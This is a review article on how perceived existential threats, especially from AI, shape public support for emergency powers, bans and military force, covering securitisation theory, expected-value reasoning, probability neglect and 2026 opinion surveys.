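# Perceived Existential Threat and Public Support for Extraordinary Measures

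## What existential threats and extraordinary measures are

People who believe that a catastrophe is near may accept measures they would otherwise reject, such as emergency powers, bans, surveillance or a first strike on another country. Psychologists and political scientists have looked for this effect in opinion surveys, experiments and public reactions to real crises. Their results are relevant to the current debate about artificial intelligence (AI), because several legislators now describe it as a danger to the human species and propose laws on that ground.

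In a hypothetical case, a government announces that an AI project abroad may end human control of events within weeks. Ministers say they cannot publish the evidence. They ask the legislature for ninety days of emergency powers to seize data centres, read engineers' messages, hold suspects without charge and, if the foreign project continues, attack it. Scholars of international relations call this kind of move securitisation, which means presenting an issue as an existential threat so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Researchers want to know whether believing such an announcement makes citizens more willing to grant the powers, and if so which ones, and whether granting them would be a mistake.

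### Threats to a state, a way of life or humanity

An existential threat is a danger that people believe could end the thing it threatens. That thing may be a state, a way of life or humanity, and speakers often don't say which they mean. The foreign AI project could threaten any of these. It could let a rival subjugate the country, it could end self-government or a religious tradition while leaving everyone alive, or the AI could escape its makers' control and kill or disempower people everywhere.

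Politicians who want the same law can have different threats in mind. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes a British lawmaker who wants to ban superintelligent AI (AI that surpasses people at mental work in general) as "a threat to our national security" and a matter of sovereignty. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a similar ban because, he said in a speech, AI could "threaten the very existence of humanity" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). The one-page summary of his bill (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*) combines the two threats. The bill would outlaw, among other systems, AI able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

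Whether a threat is to a state, to humanity or to a democratic way of life changes what a study tests. A description of a danger to the state usually includes an enemy, so a respondent who then favours a strike may be acting on hostility to that enemy as much as on fear. A danger to humanity needs no enemy, and a treaty becomes a sensible response because the rival's citizens would lose everything too. People can also outlive their state, but human extinction includes their own death, so reading about it also reminds respondents of their mortality, which psychologists study as a separate influence on attitudes. When the threat is to a democratic way of life, rule by decree may destroy what it is supposed to protect, which gives a respondent who takes the threat seriously a reason to oppose it.

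Researchers have closely studied terrorist attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed many people but did not come close to ending humanity. Applying those findings to AI requires assuming that people react to a threat to all of humanity in much the same way as they react to a threat to some people's lives.

Perceived threat is a person's judgement of how likely and how severe a danger is, while anxiety is the unpleasant emotion of feeling exposed to it. A person can put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five without feeling anxious, or feel anxious about a danger they think is remote. Perceived threat and anxiety may have different political effects, so researchers need to measure them separately.

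### A ladder of measures

An extraordinary measure is a policy that suspends normal rules, rights or procedures, or imposes burdens people would refuse in ordinary times. In the hypothetical case, these measures might range from mild to extreme.

| Measure | What it would mean in the case above |
|---|---|
| Safety standards | AI firms at home must pass tests before they release a model |
| Costly taxes | A levy on computing power makes large models expensive to train |
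| Bans | Nobody may train a model above a set capability, on pain of prison |
| Surveillance and suspended rights | Police read engineers' messages and hold suspects without charge |
| Rule by decree | The head of government makes law alone and may postpone elections |
| Military force | The air force destroys the foreign project's data centres, as some writers on AI have proposed |

Safety standards are ordinary politics, and bombing a country that has not attacked is plainly extraordinary. Measures in the middle of the ladder are harder to classify because they can meet one half of the definition without the other. A legislature can pass a drastic ban by a normal vote, and an official can issue a mild order, such as switching off a single model for a day, with no vote at all. Supporting one step on the ladder also doesn't imply supporting the next. A person can want a ban, oppose a president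 who imposes it without Congress, and be horrified by the idea of an air strike. Support for a policy, support for breaking normal rules and support for violence are therefore different outcomes, and a rise in one is not evidence of a rise in the others.

Current AI proposals sit at different points on this ladder. The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy outlined on 19 November 2026, is near the bottom. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a guide for risk managers, the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from the leading developers, but would also let officials stop a model that posed "serious and immediate danger". One rung up is a bill Sanders introduced in June 2026 for a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026),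 which he introduced in March, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress legislates to protect the public from AI.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, unveiled on 23 September 2026, goes much further. It would permanently prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity, and would pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department has written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

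The ban also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Casar explained in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) that these include the capacity to deceive humans or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Del Schlangen objects in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the ban would cover products already in use. One listed characteristic is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors' own press release attributes to today's models. The objection looks like a sound reading of the text, and it makes the bill more drastic than its title suggests. Still, the sponsors are seeking this severe policy through ordinary legislation, and nothing in their summary suspends elections, courts or civil rights.

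Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, when Sanders was still urging his colleagues to act. The Associated Press had given it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress (*‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, Fortune, 2026). The bill lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI.

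The AI Kill Switch Act would have Congress grant a narrow emergency power in advance. Under the bill, which Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced in July, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down an AI system able to cause catastrophic harm. The trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes as a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend. Many events would fit that description without posing an existential threat. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that it is unclear who would use such a switch, on what and when. Poll respondents who say they support "emergency shutdown powers" may therefore have very different powers in mind.

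### How to read the studies

Suppose a pollster finds that the people who fear AI most also support emergency powers most strongly. Fear may not be the cause of this correlation. Distrust of technology companies could produce both attitudes, or people who already favor strong government may emphasize dangers that would justify it.

Random assignment deals with this. In a survey experiment, researchers might randomly assign 1,000 respondents to read the announcement about the foreign AI project and another 1,000 to read a dull account of the same project with no warning. Because chance decides who reads which text, the groups start out alike on average in their distrust, their politics and everything else. If the first group then shows clearly more support for emergency powers, the text caused the difference. It is harder to tell which part of the text did so, since the warning also mentions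 foreigners and a deadline.

For that reason, researchers add a manipulation check, a question that shows whether the text changed what they meant it to change. In this case, they would ask how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. If the two groups give the same answer, the warning failed to raise perceived threat, so finding no difference in their support for emergency powers would not test the theory.

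Researchers often report the size of the difference as *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If support on a seven-point scale has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the warning raises the average by 0.3, then *d* = 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2, which by convention counts as small.

Converting *d* into percentage points requires assuming that willingness follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and that a person says yes once her willingness passes some threshold. If half the comparison group says yes, the threshold is at that group's average. Shifting the curve up by 0.2 standard deviations then puts 58 percent of people above the threshold, a gain of 8 points. But if only 10 percent of the comparison group says yes, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above average. The same shift reduces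 that distance to 1.08, and support rises to 14 percent. For a measure that starts at 2 percent, it adds about one point. So the same effect can decide a close referendum on a ban but barely change support for air strikes if few people favor them to begin with. Even that small change may matter, since one percent of a large country is many people.

Selective reporting is one of two problems that affect whole literatures more than single studies. A researcher who tests ten unrelated measures, each with the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive, has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one spurious effect (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and can write the paper around it. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers publicly file their hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data, so that readers can compare the plan with the paper.

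The other is publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and of researchers to leave dull ones unpublished. It hides failed studies and inflates the effects reported in successful ones. An experiment with 50 people in each group needs an observed *d* of about 0.4 to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. If the true effect is 0.2, such an experiment can reach significance only by overestimating it about twofold or more, and if journals publish only significant results, every published estimate will be too high. Small studies that all report impressive results therefore warrant some suspicion.

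What people say in surveys can also differ from what they do. Respondents can endorse emergency powers knowing that no one will be arrested as a result. Voting, paying a tax, obeying a curfew or protesting against one are better evidence of people's views, but the motives behind these actions can be unclear. Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans oppose AI data centres in their area, and Giella reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting them in the November 2026 elections. The votes are consistent with the poll, but voters may have been more concerned about electricity bills than human extinction, and ballots do not record their reasons.

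### Overreaction and underreaction

Overreaction means accepting a measure that, given the evidence at the time, is expected to cause more harm than it prevents. Underreaction means refusing a measure that is expected to prevent more harm than it causes. If *C* is the expected harm of the measure, *H* is the harm of the catastrophe and Δ*p* is the amount by which the measure lowers the catastrophe's probability, then accepting the measure is an overreaction when *C* > Δ*p* × *H*, and refusing it is an underreaction when *C* < Δ*p* × *H*.

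Suppose a disaster would kill ten million people, and emergency powers would do harm equivalent to 20,000 deaths. If the powers cut the probability of disaster by one percentage point, they save 100,000 lives in expectation, and it would be a mistake to refuse them. If they cut it by only a tenth of a point, they save 10,000, and it would be a mistake to accept them because the harm is greater than the benefit. The decision should be judged by what could be expected at the time. A country that takes a sensible precaution has not overreacted if no disaster follows, just as a homeowner was not wrong to buy insurance if the house never burns down.

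The relevant quantity is Δ*p*, the change in the probability of disaster that a measure produces, but a frightened public can easily judge the measure by the probability of disaster itself. In the hypothetical case, citizens might be right that the foreign project is deadly, but detaining engineers at home would still do almost nothing to stop it.

The formula works poorly for threats to humanity because it can justify nearly any measure. With eight billion lives at stake, lowering the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point saves 80,000 lives in expectation, before counting future generations. This argument is limited because nobody can measure Δ*p* that precisely, and because drastic measures can increase the risk. For example, a strike may start a nuclear war, and emergency powers may remove the critics who would have caught a mistake.

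Informed people disagree about the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act for this kind of reason. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that the "most likely outcome" of the present course is an existential catastrophe for humanity. If he is right, the ban could prevent great harm. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone because he thinks it goes too far. Sanders replies to such critics that he "would rather be safe than sorry". That is a good answer if the ban does little harm, but a weaker one if it delays the "medical breakthroughs" that Casar hopes for from AI.

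An experiment in which a warning raises support for a ban does not by itself show overreaction, because readers may have started with too little concern and ended with about the right amount. To test for overreaction, researchers have to vary the strength of the evidence for the threat, or the chance that the measure would work, and see whether support changes accordingly. If people support emergency powers as readily on a rumour as on proof, or support a useless power as readily as an effective one, something other than weighing harms is driving their support.

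## Why fear might make drastic measures acceptable, and why it might not

Theorists disagree about how fear affects support for emergency powers. Some expect frightened people to be willing to grant them, while others expect people to avoid thinking about the danger or to become more cautious about using force.

### How a speaker declares an emergency

Ole Wæver, a Danish political scientist, developed the idea of securitisation in a 1989 working paper. He drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that some sentences perform an action instead of describing something. A groom who says "I do", for example, marries by saying it. Wæver thought that a head of state who calls something a security problem similarly performs an action, by claiming a special right to use whatever means are needed to block the danger.

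Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde turned this into a full theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, sets out its steps. A speaker tells an audience that something it values will not survive unless the government acts at once, and asks for measures outside the normal rules. The audience accepts or rejects both the description of the danger and the measures. If it accepts both, the speaker can break rules that would otherwise bind him. In the case of the foreign AI project, the ministers are the speakers, and the legislature and voters are the audience.

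The claim that survival is at stake is supposed to be the main reason people accept drastic measures. Wæver reasoned that people let a government overrule normal procedures only if they think those procedures will end in disaster, not just badly. In the theory, acceptance also depends on "facilitating conditions", such as the speaker's standing and a favourable setting. This makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can blame any refusal on unfavourable conditions. Stritzel (2007) complained of vagueness and internal tensions in the founders' account.

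A fair test of securitization theory would hold the speaker and setting fixed and randomly vary whether the speaker calls the danger existential or only serious. If both versions produced equal support for breaking the rules, the theory's distinctive claim would be wrong. Researchers who use the theory have mostly studied speeches and policies instead. In *An Experimental Agenda for Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson (2017) urged them to run experiments to learn when such appeals succeed.

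Real audiences are often divided. *Incorporating Emotion into Securitisation Studies*, a doctoral thesis (McGillen, 2021), begins with Donald Trump's first Oval Office address, in which he warned some 40 million viewers of a security crisis at the Mexican border and asked for $5.7 billion for a barrier. In a 2019 poll, 51 percent of respondents agreed that there was a security crisis, and 49 percent favoured the barrier. Trump declared a national emergency anyway. Under the 1998 theory, it is unclear whether he succeeded, because about half of the public had not accepted his case.

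In *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures* (2016), Rita Floyd, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, argues that securitisation is complete when a speaker identifies a threat that justifies a response, the speaker or someone under the speaker's orders changes what they do, and the speaker justifies the change by citing that threat. The response may be ordinary, and it need not make anyone safer.

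Floyd does not require an audience's approval for securitisation, because approval has no consistent effect. She treats the speaker's words as a warning to an aggressor, a promise to protect someone, or both. If the foreign government heeds the warning and closes its AI project, the ministers have nothing left to do, so the audience's acceptance has prevented securitisation. If citizens reject the promise of protection, the ministers can drop the matter or go ahead anyway. Floyd calls the second choice paternalism and gives the example of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when there was no evidence that ordinary Iraqis wanted the United States to free them. She also does not require the speaker to claim that the threat is existential, since governments treat threats to their citizens' welfare as security matters too.

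Floyd's test requires a speaker with the power to act. A senator who warns of human extinction and asks his colleagues for a ban is making what she calls a securitising request, and securitisation begins only if someone in authority acts on it.

Wertman and Kaunert (2022), in *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, defend the concept of the audience by asking which audience a speaker needs. They build on a distinction between formal support, which comes from a body with legal authority, and moral support from the wider public. Tony Blair's government obtained a vote in parliament before it joined the Iraq war. King Fahd of Saudi Arabia, facing an Iraqi army in Kuwait in 1990, had to obtain a religious ruling before admitting half a million American soldiers. In 2003 the U.S. Senate rejected Total Information Awareness, a surveillance programme that the Secretary of Defense supported, so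 that attempt at securitisation failed.

Floyd is right that governments sometimes act without consent. But her version includes little about what citizens will accept, so opinion research can hardly confirm or refute it. The 1998 version includes a claim about audiences, and surveys can test the part about moral support, though they cannot show what a legislature would do.

### What the arithmetic allows

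People can accept drastic measures without hearing a persuasive speaker if they use expected-value reasoning, which compares the harm a measure prevents with the harm it does. The same comparison defines overreaction. When the possible loss is human extinction, a person who reasons this way will accept terrible things. Suppose the emergency powers would kill one million people, or one in 8,000 of the world's eight billion. That person would accept the powers if they lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. A cut of 0.05 points would save four million lives in expectation, four times the number killed.

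An error in the estimate can easily reverse that answer. If the powers actually cut the risk by 0.005 percentage points, they save 400,000 lives and lose a million. Uncertainty alone does not have this effect. Someone who gives even odds to 0.05 and 0.005 should use the average, 0.0275, at which the powers still save more lives than they lose. Bias is the greater worry. Officials who compare many measures and pick the one with the highest estimated benefit will tend to pick one they have overestimated, and ministers who already wanted the powers have a reason to round the estimate up.

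The calculation should also include side effects. Suppose the powers include an air strike that cuts the risk of extinction by 0.05 percentage points but adds one percentage point to the chance of a war that would kill 500 million people. The added risk of war amounts to five million expected deaths, so a measure that seemed to save a net three million lives would instead lose two million. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when travellers who fear hijackers drive instead of flying. Sunstein and Zeckhauser list this among the harms of overreaction in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*.

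False alarms can make drastic measures do more harm than good. If an intelligence agency examined 20,000 AI projects, one of them deadly, it might have a 90 percent chance of flagging the deadly one but wrongly flag 5 percent of the rest, about 1,000 projects. Using extraordinary powers against the deadly project would cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, which is worth 800 million lives. A government that used the powers after every warning would save 720 million lives in expectation (0.9 × 800 million) but sacrifice about a billion, or about a million for each false alarm. If the agency wrongly flagged only 1 percent, the government would sacrifice about 200 million lives, and the policy would save more than it sacrificed. Extinction would be equally terrible in both cases, so a government cannot justify the powers by the severity of the threat alone.

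If the formula accurately describes the public, support for a measure should rise with its effect and fall with its drawbacks, and vivid wording should make no difference unless it changes what people believe about either. Survey results could contradict these predictions without refuting the formula as advice.

### Whether safety can make authoritarian power legitimate

Calculating whether a measure is worthwhile does not determine who may impose it, or whether some rights should be excluded from the calculation. Political theorists have debated both questions in relation to climate change, which some of them regard as an existential threat to organised society.

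In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, Ross Mittiga (2021) argues that a government has "foundational" legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. It has "contingent" legitimacy if it uses its power in ways they can accept, which today usually means holding elections and respecting individual rights. Standards of acceptable rule have changed over time (a ruler's ancestry once mattered a great deal), but every government has had to protect its people. Democracy also cannot last where people lack food or basic security. So when the two conflict, Mittiga puts safety first and concludes that a legitimate government may have to suspend some rights or democratic procedures.

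Mittiga attaches conditions to emergency powers, taken from the ethics of war. A government may use them only if no other remedy is available at the speed or scale needed and they have a reasonable chance of ending the emergency, and then only as far as the emergency requires. In 2019, Chile's government answered protests over a metro fare rise with martial law and curfews. Mittiga thinks it failed to meet these conditions, because other remedies were available and the government's own forces were the main source of danger. He calls his argument a warning that people who dislike authoritarian power should prevent the emergencies that would justify it.

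The political scientists Nomi Claire Lazar and Jeremy Wallace (2025) think that emergency rule is dangerous and that climate change does not call for it. In *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, they hold that emergency powers are necessary only when a danger is urgent, sudden and temporary, because otherwise "There is time to make laws." Climate change is urgent but will last for generations. They argue that people who want to bypass the legislature believe democracy *could* act but *will not*, and that this amounts to rejecting democracy.

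Lazar and Wallace also think the habit is dangerous. Leaders of Germany's Weimar Republic, frustrated by legislative failure, governed repeatedly through emergency presidential powers. Rule by decree came to seem normal, which made it easier for Hitler to have civil liberties suspended the day after the Reichstag burned in February 1933. Lazar and Wallace add that authoritarian rulers cut themselves off from bad news. Chinese officials, for example, have switched off air-quality monitors when pollution rose. Frequent talk of emergency can also dull people's response to real emergencies, which is a further harm of false alarms. Some citizens already resist wildfire evacuation orders as an abuse of power.

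Mittiga (2025) replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Democracy* with *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*. He agrees that emergency powers are legitimate only when necessary, and denies that he supports authoritarian regimes, but he disagrees that an emergency must be sudden. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth late this century, and that only decades of sweeping action can deflect it. Mittiga thinks this is plainly an emergency, though it is neither sudden nor brief. He also rejects the idea that the only options are Western governments as they are and rule on the Chinese model, and proposes citizens' assemblies, ideally chosen by lot, with real legal authority.

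The asteroid example shows that a slow danger can be as grave as a fast one, but not that a legislature with decades to act must be bypassed. To justify bypassing it, Mittiga has to count a parliament's refusal to act as a kind of necessity, and this is his real disagreement with his critics. The evidence supports his claim that neither democracies nor dictatorships have cut emissions nearly enough. But his reply that nobody claims authoritarian regimes have succeeded is hard to reconcile with his first article, which credited several of them with stringent climate policies.

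The AI emergency fits Lazar and Wallace's definition better than climate change does because there are only weeks to act. But the ministers are keeping their evidence secret, so neither a court nor the public can check whether the powers are necessary. An experiment could test whether citizens think as Lazar and Wallace do. Those who do should support emergency powers when the deadline is weeks away and refuse them when it is decades away, however bad the catastrophe.

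### When people ignore the odds

Mittiga and his critics all want emergency powers to depend on how much they would help. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, doubts that frightened people think this way. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that when a risk stirs strong emotion, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is. When a speaker describes a vivid harm, listeners picture it and feel nearly as afraid at one chance in a million as at one in a thousand. Their support for a remedy then depends on how afraid they are.

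Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, provided the best-known evidence. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a possible penalty. When the penalty was losing $20, the median answer was $1 for a 1 percent chance of the loss and $18 for a 99 percent chance, close to the expected losses of $0.20 and $19.80. When the penalty was a painful electric shock, the median answers were $7 and $10 for the same probabilities, so making the shock 99 times as likely raised the amount by less than half. In another experiment, people who read a vivid account of cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water offered no more to remove a risk that was ten times larger.

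These results imply that probability neglect can cause underreaction as well as overreaction. If the step from no risk to a 1 percent risk produces most of the fear, people will value removing that last 1 percent highly, but may feel no benefit from cutting a risk from 60 percent to 20 percent. A minister who promises to end the AI threat would therefore win more support than one who offers to halve it, even if the second measure would save more lives.

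*Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) extends the argument to terrorism, which often worries people more than larger everyday risks do. It is doubtful that the argument also applies to human extinction. Extinction is more abstract and harder to imagine than a shock or a hijacking, and people who feel nothing about it have no strong emotion to make them ignore its probability. It would seriously weaken the theory if respondents frightened by a vivid account of an AI catastrophe still adjusted their support for drastic measures closely to the stated probability.

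### Fear with and without a remedy

In the explanations so far, fear leads people to act. Health researchers have long suspected that it can also make people do nothing, because some smokers who see frightening pictures of diseased lungs dismiss the warning and keep smoking. Kim Witte, a communication scholar, proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain when this happens.

According to the model, people who receive a warning first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They ignore it if it seems trivial, but if it seems serious they become afraid and judge their efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out. When both threat and efficacy are high, people try to control the danger, for instance by giving up smoking. When the threat is high but efficacy is low, they try to control their fear instead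 by denying the danger, avoiding thinking about it, or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

The model needs adjusting for extraordinary measures, because a citizen cannot close a foreign data centre herself. Efficacy here means her belief that the government's measure would work, and perhaps that her own vote or protest could help bring it about. The adjusted model predicts that a terrifying announcement with no credible remedy will persuade many people that AI risk is hype. This fits McGillen's experiments on securitisation, in which messages that aroused fear and then reduced it won the most support.

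The model gives no reason to expect people to prefer drastic remedies. If ministers convince a frightened public that mandatory safety tests would prevent the catastrophe, the model predicts that people will support the tests and see little need for detention without charge. If a study offers respondents only emergency powers, researchers could easily mistake a wish for any effective remedy for a preference for authoritarian ones. It would count against the model if a warning that offered no believable solution raised support as much as a warning that offered one.

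### Perceived threat and anxiety

Witte's model treats fear largely as a product of how people judge the danger. However, *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) draws on clinical and physiological research to argue that people's emotional reactions to a risky situation often differ from their own assessment of it.

Perceived threat and anxiety may lead to opposite political choices. A person who judges that a foreign AI project is likely to be deadly has a reason to want it destroyed, and may feel angry at the people running it. An anxious person feels exposed and uncertain, so she sees more ways for an attack to go wrong and prefers to avoid it. The political scientist Leonie Huddy and her colleagues found this split among Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Research on anger suggests a possible explanation. According to the Association for Psychological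 Science, Jennifer Lerner and Roxana Gonzalez, then at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that anger numbs people to risk and makes them feel in control, and Lerner predicted that fear does the opposite.

It is less obvious which choice is cautious when extinction is at stake. Bombing the project and leaving it alone are both risky, and an anxious person might see either as the greater risk. She might also oppose an air strike but welcome surveillance at home because it feels protective. The prediction is therefore clearest for military force, and it would be wrong if perceived threat and anxiety, measured separately, both raised support for an attack. Fear of one's own death may also influence support, since terror management theory holds that reminders of death make people defend their group's values more fiercely.

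All these theories may also exaggerate the role of fear. In *Security vs. civil liberties*, a survey experiment in Germany, Jäger argues that people's willingness to restrict civil liberties depends partly on whether they share the policymakers' ideology. A government's supporters might accept the ministers' announcement and its opponents reject it, even if both groups are equally afraid.

### Where the theories disagree

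One survey experiment could test several of these predictions against one another by varying how the announcement describes the danger, how likely it says the catastrophe is, and whether it says the powers would work.

| Theory | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Securitisation (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde) | Support for breaking rules rises when a credible speaker calls the danger existential | Calling the same danger merely serious wins as much support |
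| Securitisation (Floyd) | Governments can act on a declared threat without public approval or an existential claim | Governments act only when an audience approves and the claim is existential |
| Expected value | Support rises with the measure's effect on the risk and falls with its cost | Useless and effective measures win equal support |
| Probability neglect | Once people are frightened, support barely changes with the odds | Frightened people adjust their support closely to the odds |
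| Extended parallel process model | A grave threat raises support if people think the measure works, and otherwise leads to denial | A warning without a believable remedy raises support just as much |
| Perceived threat versus anxiety | Perceived threat raises support for an attack and anxiety lowers it | Both raise support for an attack |

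## Surveys of threat beliefs and support for drastic action

Surveys can show whether people who expect a catastrophe also favour drastic measures against it. The most direct evidence comes from a study of belief in the end of the world, though there are more polls about AI. In 2026, these polls found that most Americans were worried about AI, but the share who wanted to stop it depended heavily on which other options the pollster offered.

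### Expecting the end of the world

Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in Canada and the United States, followed by a preregistered survey of 1,409 American adults. They recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. Nearly a third of the Americans said the world would end in their lifetime. Billet explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people take the end of the world to mean human extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and some the destruction of the Earth.

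The researchers then randomly assigned respondents to five kinds of global risk, with about 280 people in each group. The risks were economic (such as a debt crisis), environmental (natural disasters), geopolitical (nuclear war), societal (a pandemic) and technological (AI or disinformation). Respondents rated how severe their risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support "extreme actions" to address it. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) lists three such actions: spending 10 percent of U.S. gross domestic product (about $3 trillion a year) on the risk, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government along with the whole existing social order.

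The questionnaire measured five dimensions of belief, and they predicted different responses.

| Dimension | What it measures | Responses of people who scored high |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | How soon the end will come | Saw risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Human causation | Whether people will bring it about | Saw risks as more severe |
| Divine causation | Whether God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Gave less support to extreme action |
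| Personal control | How much influence one has over the outcome | Tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |
| Emotional valence | Whether the end will be a good thing | Tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |

The result for human causation is less settled than the others. UBC Psychology's announcement, *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, reports that people who think the end is both near and caused by humans are more supportive of extreme action. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, says only that people who blamed humans took the risks more seriously.

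People who think the end is near have a personal stake in preventing it and little time for ordinary politics. Billet told DW that people who expect the end in their lifetime see global risks as more severe, fear them more and want costly action to stop them. This explanation combines perceived threat with fear, so it leaves open which of the two matters. Expecting the end soon could also have reduced support, because someone who sees no future for the community has little reason to pay higher taxes for it. It probably raises support only among people who think they can still avert the end.

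People who believe in a divinely caused end lack that reason to act. If God has fixed the outcome, no human measure can lower the probability of disaster, so Δ*p* is zero. Some believers may not want to avert the end at all. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes research in which young evangelical students saw the apocalypse as a chance for renewal, but says the evidence linking such beliefs to climate attitudes is mixed.

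People who think the end will be good gave more support to extreme action, which is harder to explain. The researchers found this puzzling, and the pattern remained when they accounted for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. The choice of actions may be part of the answer, since a person who looks forward to a new world might like the idea of overthrowing the current government, whether or not this prevents a pandemic. Spending a tenth of national income is a policy, martial law suspends normal rules, and overthrowing the government probably involves violence, so a rise in overall support for "extreme action" could come from any of the three.

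A habit of agreeing with survey questions might also contribute to these correlations. Someone who tends to say yes will agree that the end is near, that it will be good and that martial law is acceptable, so the three answers will correlate. But that habit cannot explain why belief in divine causation predicted *less* support, which makes this finding the most convincing of the set.

StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that end-of-world beliefs together accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and 16 percent of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. Both figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.4 (the square root of 0.15 is 0.39), which is substantial for an attitude survey. The percentages concern judgements of risk, so the link with extreme action could be stronger or weaker.

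Random assignment made the five risk groups alike, so the researchers could fairly compare reactions to AI with reactions to nuclear war. They did not assign beliefs, however, so believers and unbelievers may have differed in other ways. Petrova notes that the results held after the researchers controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism. Even so, causation may run the other way, since a person who already wants to overthrow the government may find stories of imminent collapse attractive.

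*The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs, attitudes, and behaviors* reports six studies in which people's general beliefs about the world were consistently associated with how threatening they found a pandemic and whether they intended to protect themselves. But when the researchers tried to change those beliefs experimentally, perceptions and intentions stayed the same. The manipulations may have been too brief to shift such deep beliefs, or the beliefs may not have caused the perceptions and intentions.

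### How worried Americans are about AI

Several organisations polled Americans about AI in September 2026, when warnings about rogue AI agents and industry leaders' calls for a slowdown were in the news. They asked about different things, and their headline figures are easy to confuse.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned, 35 percent were somewhat concerned, and 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The 73 percent who expressed concern did not necessarily expect a catastrophe, because a person can be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely. It is also unclear whether most of them had rogue AI in mind, since 52 percent of adults were more worried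 about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17 percent who were "almost certain" that it could. Only 22 percent put the risk at very small or none. The 17 percent figure is hard to interpret because of the word "could". Some people may have been almost certain that AI will be capable of destroying humanity, but not that it will do so.

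These figures look high compared with the percentages people give when asked for a number. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that the median American put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5 percent. The average was 15 to 20 percent because a minority gave very high answers. Extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from AI, so either opinion had shifted by September or many people call 5 percent a moderate chance. The study's samples were also small and recruited online, so they may not represent the country.

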